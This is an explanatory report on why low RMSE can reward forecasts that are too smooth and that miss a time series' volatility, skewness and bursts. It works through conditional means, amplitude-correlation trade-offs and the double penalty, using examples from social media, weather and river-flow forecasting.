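# Why RMSE can miss the volatility and skewness of a time series

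## Point forecasts, error measures and the shape of a series

A time series is a run of measurements in order of time, such as the number of posts about some topic in each hour of a week. People who forecast such a series often judge the result by its root mean squared error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical distance between forecast and outcome, with large misses counting extra. A forecast can have a low RMSE and still look nothing like the series it predicts. Eight hours of made-up data are enough to see it:

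| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual posts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Smooth forecast | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Jagged forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

The jagged forecast has the right quiet level and a burst of the right size, but the burst comes two hours late. Its RMSE is 20.0, compared with 13.2 for the flat line, so the flat line is clearly better on this measure, even though most people would say that only the jagged forecast looks like the data.

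Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022) found a similar split in real data in *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries*, where they forecast a week of hourly Twitter activity about China's Belt and Road projects in East Africa. A standard statistical model called ARIMA had an RMSE of 431, against 732 for a forecast that replayed the previous week. The standard deviation of the ARIMA forecast, however, differed from that of the real series by 294 posts an hour, against 213 for the replay. Its skewness, a measure of how lopsided the values are, was off by 3.09, against 0.08 for the replay. Deciding whether the fault lies in the forecast or in the measure requires defining some terms.

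### Forecasts and their errors

A point forecast is a single predicted number for each future time step, with no statement of uncertainty. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, treat it as one statistic, the mean or the median, of the distribution of possible future values. The forecast origin is the last moment for which the forecaster has data. The horizon is the number of steps from the origin to the step being predicted, and the window is the run of future steps that the forecast covers. For example, a forecast made at midnight on Sunday for every hour of the coming week has one origin, a window of 168 hours, and horizons from 1 to 168.

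In this report, $y_t$ is the outcome at step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is its forecast, and $n$ is the number of steps. Three point-error metrics appear repeatedly below: RMSE, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE).

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(y_1-\hat{y}_1)^2+(y_2-\hat{y}_2)^2+\dots+(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2}{n}}$$

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|$$

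$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{200\,|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|}$$

RMSE and MAE are in the units of the data, here posts per hour. RMSE squares each error, so a miss of 40 counts sixteen times as much as a miss of 10, compared with four times as much in MAE. Because of the squaring, the forecast with the lowest expected RMSE is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that could follow a given past. sMAPE is a percentage, and each step contributes between 0 and 200. Despite the "symmetric" in its name, it penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high by the same amount, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 gives an error of 66.7 and a forecast of 150 gives an error of 40.

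The three metrics can rank forecasts differently. In the eight-hour example, the flat line also has the lower MAE (8.75 against 10), but the jagged forecast has the lower sMAPE (33.3 against 48.5). This is because the flat line is 5 posts too high in each of the seven quiet hours, which is a large percentage error when the outcome is 10.

All three formulas take the difference between the forecast and the outcome at each step, then average over the steps. Reordering the table's eight columns therefore leaves the scores unchanged. The formulas don't use the relationship between neighbouring hours or the overall distribution of the forecast values.

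### Spread, skewness and bursts

The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their own mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

The numbers 8, 8, 12, 12 have a mean of 10 and each lies 2 away from it, so their standard deviation is 2. For 4, 4, 16, 16 it is 6. (Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which hardly matters over 168 hours.) In the opening example, the actual series and the jagged forecast both have a standard deviation of 13.2, and the flat line's is zero. The flat line's RMSE was also 13.2, because a flat line at the mean of the outcomes always has an RMSE equal to their standard deviation.

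Skewness describes which side of a distribution has the longer tail, positive for the right and negative for the left. von Hippel (2010), in *Skewness*, notes that right skewness is common when a quantity has a floor and no ceiling. Counts of posts are like that, since an hour can bring thousands of posts but never fewer than none. The usual measure is the third standardised moment:

$$g_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\frac{y_t-\bar{y}}{\sigma}\right)^3$$

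Skewness is the average of the cubed deviations from the mean, with each deviation divided by the standard deviation before cubing. Cubing keeps the sign, so values above the mean offset values below it, and it gives distant values more weight. The numbers 9, 10, 11 have a skewness of zero. Adding 30 raises it to 1.13. The mirror image, 9, 28, 29, 30, has a skewness of −1.13.

Dividing by $\sigma$ removes the units, so the actual series in the opening example would have a skewness of 2.27 whether the burst reached 50 or 500. (The flat line has no defined skewness, because the formula would divide by zero.) Von Hippel remarks that skewness rarely goes beyond 2 or 3 in either direction in practice, which makes ARIMA's miss of 3.09 on the East African data very large. He also cautions in the same entry that a single outlier can change skewness a lot, because the formula cubes deviations from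 the mean, and that a skewness of zero does not prove symmetry. For example, the set 5, 5, 9, 12, 13, 16 is asymmetric but has a skewness of exactly zero.

Ng and colleagues multiply $g_1$ by $\sqrt{n(n-1)}/(n-2)$ to correct for sample size. This adds less than one per cent over 168 hours and about 25 per cent over eight hours. Their printed formula leaves out the cube, which must be a mistake, because without it every series would have a skewness of zero.

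A burst is a short run of values far above the usual level, such as the 48, 61 and 35 in the series 11, 9, 48, 61, 35, 12, 10. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as a burst. Rare bursts raise both the standard deviation and the skewness, but a series can have a large standard deviation without being skewed. For example, a series that alternates between 10 and 50 has a standard deviation of 20 and no skewness, because high values are as common as low ones.

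### Three things called volatility

Writers on forecasting use "volatility" for at least three quantities.

- **The spread of the values in a window**, measured by the standard deviation. Ng and colleagues mean this.
- **The size of the changes from one step to the next.** The series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and the series 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5 contain the same numbers, so both have a standard deviation of 2.29. But the average step is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a family of "scaled" error measures that use this average step as a yardstick, dividing each forecast error by it.
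- **Conditional volatility**, the usual sense in finance: how uncertain the next value is, given the past. It belongs to the distribution of what might happen next, so nobody can read it off a single outcome.

The finance sense of volatility is most likely to cause confusion. The classic way to forecast it is Robert Engle's ARCH model (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity). In the simplest version, the variance of tomorrow's return is a constant plus a multiple of the square of today's return. With a constant of 1 and a multiple of 0.5, a day with no price change gives a standard deviation of 1 for tomorrow, and a day with a return of 4 gives a standard deviation of 3. Even then, tomorrow's return may be close to zero. As Hewamalage and colleagues stress, stock returns are close to unpredictable from past prices, but their volatility is predictable. Engle won a Nobel prize in 2003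 for this finding. So a forecaster can forecast conditional volatility well and still issue a nearly flat point forecast of returns.

From here on, "volatility" alone means the first of the three, the standard deviation of the values over a window. "Conditional volatility" refers to the finance sense.

### One origin or many

There are two ways to collect forecasts before scoring them, and they can give very different pictures of the same method. Suppose a forecaster issues a new three-hour forecast every hour:

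| Origin | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 |
| 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 |

Each cell shows the hour being forecast. A row contains all the steps of one window from one origin, while a column contains one fixed horizon across many origins. In *tsCV {forecast}*, the manual page for a function in the R programming language, Hyndman describes output in this layout, with the forecast errors for each horizon in a separate column. A weather service that checks a year of its three-day forecasts reads down a column. Ng and colleagues read along a single 168-hour row in their main comparison.

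A forecaster who predicts a row of values from a single origin has no newer data for the last hour than for the first. Hewamalage and colleagues object that a long row mixes very different problems, since the most recent values may dominate a forecast one step ahead but be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season matter most. A single row is also a small sample, and Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that one outlier or level shift can make a poor model score better than a more appropriate one. He recommends moving the origin forward through the data to guard against this.

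The choice between a row and a column also changes how much a forecast appears to vary. The naive method predicts that every future value will equal the last one observed. Along a row, where all the forecasts come from a single origin, this gives a horizontal line with a standard deviation of zero. Down the one-step column, where the origin moves, it gives a copy of the data one step late, with almost the same standard deviation and skewness. Hewamalage and colleagues ran this method both ways on a monthly series with a yearly cycle, and the RMSE was 37.1 from a single origin and 31.2 with a moving one. A finding that a method's forecasts vary too little, or vary enough, therefore applies to the way those forecasts were collected and may not hold for the other way.

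### Three baselines

A baseline is a simple or standard method that gives newer methods something to beat. Three of them come up repeatedly.

**Persistence** repeats recent data. The version in the last example, which repeats a single value, usually goes by the name of naïve forecast. Ng and colleagues use a different version that they call the Shifted Baseline, and it copies a whole block. If the window has $S$ steps and the origin is $T$, then

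$$\hat{y}_{T+k} = y_{T+k-S}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,S.$$

Below, "persistence baseline" means a forecast that repeats the previous block of data. For a week of hourly data, the forecast for next Tuesday at 15:00 is the value from last Tuesday at 15:00. The forecast therefore has exactly the same spread and skewness as last week's data, with bursts at the same times of the week. It needs no training.

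**ARIMA**, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past values and of the model's own past errors:

$$\hat{y}_t = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\,y_{t-i} - \sum_{j=1}^{q}\theta_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j}$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of past values and past errors that the model uses, the $\varepsilon$ terms are those errors, and the weights $\phi$ and $\theta$ come from fitting the model to data. The "integrated" part means that the forecaster may first replace the values with their step-to-step changes to remove a drifting level. Beyond the first step, the model uses its own forecasts in place of the missing observations, and the unknown future errors are set to zero. In a model with a constant of 5 and a single weight of 0.5 on the previous value, a last observation of 50 during a burst gives forecasts of 30, 20,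 15, 12.5 and so on, approaching 10. The forecasts can't contain a new burst, because it would have to come from the errors, which are set to zero. With more terms, an ARIMA forecast can continue a daily rhythm. Some of the ARIMA forecasts that Ng and colleagues plotted do this, while others are close to straight lines.

**Hawkes processes** model single events, such as individual posts, and not hourly totals. Each event raises the chance of further events for a while. The rate at time $t$ is

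$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t}\alpha\beta\, e^{-\beta(t-t_i)}$$

where $\mu$ is a background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of past events, $\alpha$ is the number of further events that one event sets off directly, on average, and $\beta$ controls how fast the effect fades. With $\mu = 2$ events an hour, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a single event lifts the rate from 2 to 2.5, and an hour later about 0.18 of that lift remains. When events come close together their effects add up, and the result is a burst. To get a forecast, Ng and colleagues fitted the three numbers to past posts, had the model generate the times of future posts, and counted those in each hour. The output is thus one possible run of events, with bursts at random hours, and they describe the resulting series as "very agitated".

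## Why the lowest squared error goes to a smooth forecast

The argument that squared error favours smooth forecasts has three steps:

1. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the conditional mean.
2. The conditional mean varies less than the outcomes do, unless the past settles the outcome completely.
3. So the forecast with the lowest expected squared error varies less than the outcomes do, even if it comes from a perfect model.

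The first two statements have short proofs, so the third is hard to dispute. It is less clear how strong the effect is and how much of a real forecast's smoothness it explains.

### The conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error

Suppose the next hour will bring either 0 or 20 posts, with equal probability. A forecast of either 0 or 20 is exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half, so its expected squared error is 200. The conditional mean, 10, has the lowest expected squared error of any forecast, even though exactly 10 posts cannot occur. It is always off by 10, so its expected squared error is 100.

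The general proof is not much longer. Let $X$ be everything the forecaster knows at the origin, $Y$ the outcome, and $m = E[Y \mid X]$ the conditional mean. For any forecast $a$ that the forecaster makes from $X$,

$$E[(a-Y)^2 \mid X] = (a-m)^2 + \text{Var}(Y \mid X).$$

This follows from writing $a - Y$ as $(a-m) + (m-Y)$ and expanding the square. The cross term averages to zero because $Y$ has mean $m$. The variance on the right does not depend on $a$, so the forecaster can only reduce the first term, which reaches zero at $a = m$. RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), so it ranks forecasts in the same order and is also lowest at $a = m$.

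In *Expectations vs. Realities*, Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026) extend the proof to forecasters who randomise, and show that any randomness in the forecast increases the expected squared error. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 20 produces a series with exactly the right spread, but the expected squared error is 200 instead of 100.

Other error measures have other optimal forecasts. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring function "consistent" for a summary of a distribution if a forecaster who reports that summary gets the best expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, and absolute error for the median. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and scored three forecasters. One knew how the simulation worked and forecast the true conditional mean each day, while the other two always forecast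 5 and always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, 5.07, against 22.73 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. But the constant 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster, 0.96 against 0.97, even though it ignores the data. An informed forecaster who reported the median instead of the mean would have scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that scoring a forecast is not meaningful unless the forecaster knows in advance which measure will be used or which summary is wanted.

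Switching from RMSE to MAE does not generally avoid the smoothing. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mean and median are equal when the possible outcomes lie symmetrically around their centre. Both measures then favour the same forecast. In Gneiting's simulation, the outcomes are heavily skewed and the conditional median is always 0.455 times the conditional mean, so the best forecast by absolute error varies less than half as much as the best forecast by squared error.

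### The conditional mean varies less than the outcomes

Suppose half of all forecast origins fall in quiet periods and half in busy ones, and that in each case two outcomes are equally likely:

| Past | Possible outcomes | Conditional mean | Conditional variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 5 or 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Busy | 20 or 40 | 30 | 100 |

A perfect forecaster alternates between 10 and 30, and these forecasts have a variance of 100. The outcomes 5, 15, 20 and 40 have a variance of 162.5. The difference, 62.5, is exactly the average of the two conditional variances. This is an instance of the law of total variance:

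$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(E[Y \mid X]) + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X)]$$

The first term on the right measures how much the conditional mean varies from one past to another. The second is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the forecaster knows the past. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the past determines the outcome. Otherwise, the conditional mean is underdispersed, meaning it varies less than the outcomes do.

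Green and colleagues turn the second term into a fraction that they call the conditional uncertainty gap. For a forecast $h$ steps ahead,

$$\text{Gap}_h = \frac{E[\text{Var}(Y_h \mid X)]}{\text{Var}(Y_h)}.$$

A gap of 0 means the past determines the outcome, and a gap of 1 means the past doesn't help predict the outcome's mean. When the forecast is the conditional mean, the amplitude ratio (the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes) is $\sqrt{1-\text{Gap}_h}$. In the example, the gap is 0.38 and the amplitude ratio is 0.78.

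The gap usually grows with the horizon. Green and colleagues measured it in a noisy version of the Mackey–Glass system, an equation with delayed feedback, by simulating 1,000 possible futures from each origin. In one setting, the gap was 0.05 at 20 steps ahead, 0.57 at 100 steps and 0.87 at 200, which correspond to amplitude ratios of 0.97, 0.66 and 0.36. A perfect forecaster's predictions for this system would therefore vary almost as much as the real series at 20 steps, but far less at 200.

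Their Theorem 1 states the third step of the argument formally. If the outcomes have a finite variance above zero and the gap is above zero, no deterministic forecaster (one who always issues the same forecast from the same past) can both minimise the expected squared error and match the marginal distribution of the outcomes. The marginal distribution is the distribution of the values alone, ignoring their order and which forecast belongs to which outcome. The proof uses the law of total variance. The conditional mean, which minimises the expected squared error, has a smaller variance than the outcomes, so its distribution can't match theirs. Any forecast with the right distribution must therefore differ from the conditional mean, which gives it a larger expected squared error.

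The theorem proves that the two distributions differ, but not that they differ by much, and few people would notice a gap of 0.05. It does show why they differ. Green and colleagues write that the best forecasts by squared error are underdispersed "not because of model misspecification" but because the future is uncertain. Evidence from weather forecasting fits this explanation. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) compared ten AI weather models with very different designs. Those trained on squared error all lost fine detail, in proportion to the part of the variance that nobody could have predicted from the starting conditions.

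### The same result inside one window

So far we have applied the law of total variance to one horizon across many origins. The forecast is usually too smooth along a single window as well, but showing this requires a separate argument.

Fix the origin. Let $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ be the path that the series will take over the window, and $m_1,\dots,m_n$ the path of conditional means. Write $V(\cdot)$ for the variance of a path's values over the window. Then

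$$E[V(Y)] = V(m) + E[V(Y-m)],$$

where the expectation runs over all the futures that could follow this one past. The proof is the same as before: split $Y$ into $m$ and the deviation $Y-m$, and the cross term vanishes because the deviation averages zero at every step. The last term is an average of variances, so it can't be negative. In terms of the conditional covariances $C_{st}$ between the outcomes at steps $s$ and $t$, it equals

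$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} C_{tt} \;-\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} C_{st}.$$

The first part is the average uncertainty about a single step. Green and colleagues show that $n$ times this quantity is the expected squared distance between the realised path and the mean path. The second part is the uncertainty about the window's overall level, which is subtracted because shifting the whole path doesn't change its spread.

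The mean path has the full spread only if the forecaster knows the exact shape of the coming week and is unsure about nothing but its overall level. In that case, every step deviates by the same amount, so the extra term is zero.

The other extreme is a burst at an unknown time. Suppose seven of eight hours bring 10 posts each and one brings 50, and the burst is equally likely to come in any hour. The conditional mean is then $10 + 40/8 = 15$ posts in every hour, which is the smooth forecast from the opening example. This forecast has a standard deviation of zero, although every possible path has a standard deviation of 13.2.

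The identity describes the variance averaged over possible futures. In a particular week, the outcome can still vary less than the mean path, for instance if an expected rush doesn't happen. So a single window in which the forecast varied more than the data is not evidence against the argument.

### The best amplitude for a given correlation

The results above describe a perfect forecaster. There is also a version for imperfect ones, and it needs no assumptions about probability at all. Take any set of forecasts $f$ and outcomes $y$, with means $\bar f$ and $\bar y$, standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$, and correlation $r$. The mean of the squared errors equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance is $r\sigma_f\sigma_y$. Therefore

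$$\text{MSE} = (\bar f-\bar y)^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2r\sigma_f\sigma_y.$$

Completing the square in $\sigma_f$ gives

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar f-\bar y)^2 + (\sigma_f - r\sigma_y)^2 + (1-r^2)\,\sigma_y^2.$$

The first term is zero if the forecasts have the right average. The last one depends only on the correlation. The middle term is zero when $\sigma_f = r\sigma_y$, so for a given correlation the best amplitude ratio is the correlation itself. (If the correlation is negative, the best choice is a flat line.)

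In *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (2009), Gupta, Kling and colleagues derived this rule for models of river flow, building on a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1988. They point out that a hydrologist wants the correlation and the amplitude ratio both to be 1, but since the correlation always falls short, tuning a model to minimise squared error tends to select a version that varies too little. A model may not allow every combination of correlation and amplitude, but when they tried random settings of a simple river model, the results covered a large part of the possible range.

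The rule explains the scores in the opening example. The jagged forecast has the right mean and standard deviation (13.2), but its burst is in the wrong hour, so its correlation with the outcomes is −0.14. Its MSE is $175 + 175 + 50 = 400$, which gives the RMSE of 20. When the correlation is negative, an amplitude of zero gives the lowest MSE, and the forecast becomes a flat line at the right average.

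How much a forecaster gains by damping depends heavily on the correlation. The table assumes outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and forecasts with the right average:

| Correlation | RMSE at full amplitude | RMSE at the best amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.9, smoothing the forecast barely lowers its RMSE. At 0.5, a forecast with a realistic amplitude only matches a flat line at the mean, whose RMSE is 1 at every correlation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' user guide, ECMWF (2015), gives the same break-even point and the 41 per cent penalty in the last row. It calls a forecast with too little variation "bad" if it comes straight from a weather model but "good" if it has been processed for end users.

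Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, illustrate the rule with a triangle. Two sides have lengths $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$, and the angle between them has cosine $r$. The length of the third side is the error, leaving aside any error in the average. If the angle, which represents the forecaster's skill, stays fixed, shortening the forecast side also shortens the error side until the two meet at a right angle. Shortening the forecast side further makes the error grow again.

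The best forecast is smooth, as well as small in amplitude, because the rule applies separately to slow and fast movements. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) split weather maps into patterns of different sizes and show that the MSE is a sum with one part for each size. Each part is lowest when the amplitude ratio at that size equals the correlation at that size, and small patterns are generally harder to predict than large ones. The same algebra works for a time series split into slow and fast cycles. If a forecaster can predict the daily cycle with a correlation of 0.95 and the hour-to-hour fluctuations with a correlation of 0.1, the best forecast keeps 95 per cent of the daily cycle's amplitude and 10 per cent of the fluctuations' amplitude, so it looks like a smooth daily wave on a plot.

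Whether such a forecast looks biased depends on which variable is regressed on the other. At the best amplitude, a regression of outcomes on forecasts has a slope of 1, so hours with a forecast of 30 posts get 30 on average. A regression of forecasts on outcomes has a slope of only $r^2$, so the forecasts for hours that turned out to be very busy were on average much too low. Gupta and colleagues found slopes of 0.96 and 0.77, respectively, for the same simulation of the Pitten River in Austria. They suggest the first regression for routine forecasts and the second for testing whether the model can forecast a flood.

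### An autoregression, ten steps ahead

All of these quantities can be worked out exactly for a first-order autoregression, a series in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus a random shock:

$$y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

If the series has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its shocks must have a variance of 0.19. Applying the equation ten times gives a value ten steps ahead of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ times the latest value, plus the accumulated effect of future shocks. The shocks average zero, so the conditional mean is 0.35 times the latest value. If the series is now at 2, the best forecast is 0.70.

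Across many origins, these forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.35 and a variance of 0.12. The accumulated shocks account for the remaining 0.88 of the total variance of 1. This 0.88 is the conditional uncertainty gap, and its square root, 0.94, is the RMSE.

There are two obvious alternatives. One is to forecast the long-run mean of 0 every time. The other is the persistence baseline with a ten-step window, which forecasts each value as the one ten steps earlier:

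| Forecast | Standard deviation | Correlation with outcomes | RMSE | Information error | Noise error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Constant mean | 0 | undefined | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Persistence baseline | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

Of the three forecasts, only the persistence baseline has the same standard deviation as the series, but its RMSE is the highest, even higher than that of a constant forecast. The conditional mean comes from a perfect model of the series, but has only about a third of the series' standard deviation.

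The last two columns use Bonavita and Geer's split of the error. Information error is the shortfall (or excess) in how much of the actual movement the forecast reproduces, and noise error is the movement in the forecast that is unrelated to the outcome. Their squares add up to the MSE. Going from the persistence baseline to the conditional mean cuts the noise error by almost two-thirds but raises the information error. Bonavita and Geer hold that a lower RMSE indicates a better forecast only if the information error has not gone up, and by that test the conditional mean is no improvement. This seems too harsh here, because at ten steps ahead the conditional mean is just the persistence forecast multiplied by 0.35. Anyone who has one can calculate the other, and both have the same correlation with the outcome. But the test does detect that the lower RMSE came entirely from damping.

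Meteorologists have long known about this damping. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports that a weighted average of persistence (repeating the latest value) and the long-run mean beats both. Murphy also reports that researchers had shown this about thirty years earlier, with little effect on how people judged forecasts. In the autoregression, the best weights at ten steps are 0.35 for the latest value and 0.65 for the mean, which gives the conditional mean. Persistence alone beats the constant mean up to six steps ahead, while the correlation is still above 0.5, and loses from the seventh step on.

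In the same series, the ranking by squared error and the mismatch in spread are the same over one window as at one horizon. From a single origin, the conditional mean forecast is 0.9 times the latest value at the first step, 0.81 times at the second, and so on, in a smooth curve towards zero. Over a ten-step window, this curve has an average variance of 0.03, compared with 0.27 for both the realised path and the persistence baseline, which is itself a piece of real data. The RMSE over all ten steps is 0.79 for the conditional mean, 1.00 for the constant mean and 1.14 for the persistence baseline.

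### Telling unavoidable smoothness from a poor model

None of this means that every smooth forecast is a good one. A model can also produce a smooth line because it has missed patterns that were there to find. Wan and colleagues give a formula that keeps the two causes apart. For any forecast $f$ that depends only on the past,

$$\text{corr}(f,Y) = \text{corr}(f,m)\times\frac{\sigma_m}{\sigma_Y}.$$

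The first factor measures how closely the forecast follows the conditional mean $m$, and a better model can raise it to at most 1. The second factor is the amplitude ratio of the conditional mean, an upper limit that no model with the same inputs can exceed. The MSE splits similarly into the average squared distance between $f$ and $m$, which a better model can reduce, and the average conditional variance, which no model with the same inputs can reduce.

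If the predictable variance is one per cent of the unpredictable variance, neither the correlation nor the amplitude ratio that minimises squared error can exceed about 0.10. Wan and colleagues partly attribute nearly flat forecasts of hourly stock returns to this kind of low predictability.

Two flawed forecasts of the autoregression, again ten steps ahead, show what to look for:

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Correlation | Slope of outcomes on forecasts | RMSE |
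|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 0.35 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 0.937 |
| Half the conditional mean | 0.17 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 0.953 |
| Best forecast without the five latest values | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.0 | 0.979 |

The forecaster who issues half the conditional mean has found the right pattern but damped it too much. This is easy to detect because the amplitude ratio (0.17) is lower than the correlation (0.35) or, equivalently, because the slope of a regression of outcomes on forecasts is above 1. Multiplying the forecasts' deviations from their mean by that slope corrects the damping. Wan and colleagues prove that after the best such rescaling, the amplitude ratio always equals the size of the correlation. If the ratio already equals the correlation, no rescaling can bring the forecast's amplitude closer to that of the data without raising the squared error. The slope is only a rough estimate on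 one short window, so a forecaster should calculate it over many origins.

The forecaster who ignores the five latest values is harder to detect, because the slope is 1 and the amplitude ratio equals the correlation, exactly as for the perfect model. But the forecast varies about 40 per cent less than the perfect model's, and its RMSE is only 4 per cent higher. The forecast has a correlation of 0.59 with the conditional mean, so the formula gives an amplitude ratio of $0.59 \times 0.35 = 0.21$, compared with 0.35 for the perfect model.

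This second kind of fault occurs in real models. Subich and colleagues tracked how well GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, forecast temperature patterns about 400 km across as it trained. After a brief start-up phase, the amplitude ratio and the correlation stayed close for the rest of training. The forecasts first became smoother, then partly sharpened again as the model learned to predict these patterns. The half-trained model's forecasts were therefore about as smooth as its skill warranted, but smoother than the data required. Subich and colleagues observe that such models learn to smooth fine detail faster than they learn to predict it. An amplitude ratio equal to the correlation is thus a sign of good scaling, but it doesn't show that the model has reached the ceiling.

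A forecaster can check whether a model has reached the conditional mean by looking for leftover signal in its errors. The conditional mean's errors average zero whatever the past was. The errors of the forecast in the table's last row do not, because outcomes tend to exceed that forecast when the latest value is high. If another model with the same inputs has a reliably higher correlation on new data, that also proves that the first model fell short. Failing to find a better model doesn't prove that the first one has reached the conditional mean, because a better one may not have been built yet.

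The true conditional mean, which is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, is known only in a simulation. Green and colleagues calculated it for their Mackey–Glass system by running many futures from each origin, and it was underdispersed even with no modelling error. A real series has only one future per origin, so they decline to estimate the gap on real data, where any estimate would mix the true uncertainty with the estimator's faults.

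The ceiling also depends on the model's inputs. A forecaster who sees only the last 20 hours of posts has no record of the same hour last week, so they can't predict much of any weekly rhythm, and the best forecast leaves that part out. With two weeks of data, the same forecaster's best forecast would vary more, even though the series itself hasn't changed.

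## Mistimed bursts and skewed data

Smoothing matters most when a forecaster knows that a burst is coming but not exactly when. Take a day in which 23 hourly values are 10 and the value at noon is 100:

| Forecast | Errors | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every hour | 90 once | 18.4 | 3.75 |
| 13.75 (the day's mean) in every hour | 86.25 once, 3.75 in the other hours | 18.0 | 7.19 |
| Burst of 100, one hour late | 90 twice | 26.0 | 7.50 |
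| Burst of 55, one hour late | 90 once, 45 once | 20.5 | 5.63 |

The forecast with the late burst of 100 is 90 too low at noon and 90 too high at 13:00, so a single timing mistake counts twice. Forecasters call this the double penalty. The flat forecast of 10 misses the burst completely but makes only one error. The late-burst forecast also has exactly the right standard deviation and skewness, but neither RMSE nor MAE measures whether a forecast matches these.

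Forecasting a burst at nearly the right time doesn't lower the RMSE either. A burst forecast for 22:00 would have the same RMSE of 26.0 as the one forecast for 13:00. *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) lists this as a separate drawback of point-by-point scoring, which poorly distinguishes near misses from large displacements.

If the burst comes at noon with probability $p$ and at some other hour otherwise, forecasting the full burst for noon gives an expected sum of squared errors of $2(1-p)\times 90^2$. The flat forecast of 10 always gives $90^2$, so forecasting the burst is better only if $p$ is above one half. The same threshold applies to absolute error. Under squared error, the forecaster can do better with a compromise, raising each hour's forecast from 10 by 90 times the probability of a burst in that hour. Under absolute error, a compromise doesn't help,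 because the best forecast for an hour is 10 if the probability is below one half and 100 if it is above.

Timing errors matter less for longer bursts. If the values stay at 100 for four hours and the forecast is one hour late, three of the four hours still match, and the forecast beats the flat line at 10. For a block-shaped burst, the forecast wins as long as the delay is less than half the length of the burst. Probabilistic forecasts have a similar threshold. In *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026), the observation was a single bell-shaped event. Once forecasts of the event were shifted by about 15 units, they scored about as well as forecasts without it.

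### The double penalty in weather and electricity forecasts

Meteorologists met the problem early, because a forecast can easily put a real storm in slightly the wrong place. Subich and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Hoffman and colleagues, which measured how far a forecast map had to be shifted and rescaled to fit the observations, while *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces the effect to a 2008 paper by Ebert. The 2024 paper adds that high-resolution forecasts are penalized more than blurry, less realistic ones, so a sharper weather model can get a worse score. Some researchers now train weather models in ways that avoid the penalty.

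A common remedy is to check whether an event occurred near a point instead of exactly at it. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses a square window about 33 km wide, because without one, a storm forecast 10 km from its true position would count as both a false alarm and a miss. The score is the number of hits divided by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. In the 24-hour example, with a window of one hour on either side, the late burst gets two hits (12:00 and 13:00), one miss (11:00) and one false alarm (14:00), for a score of 0.5, compared with 0 for the flat line.

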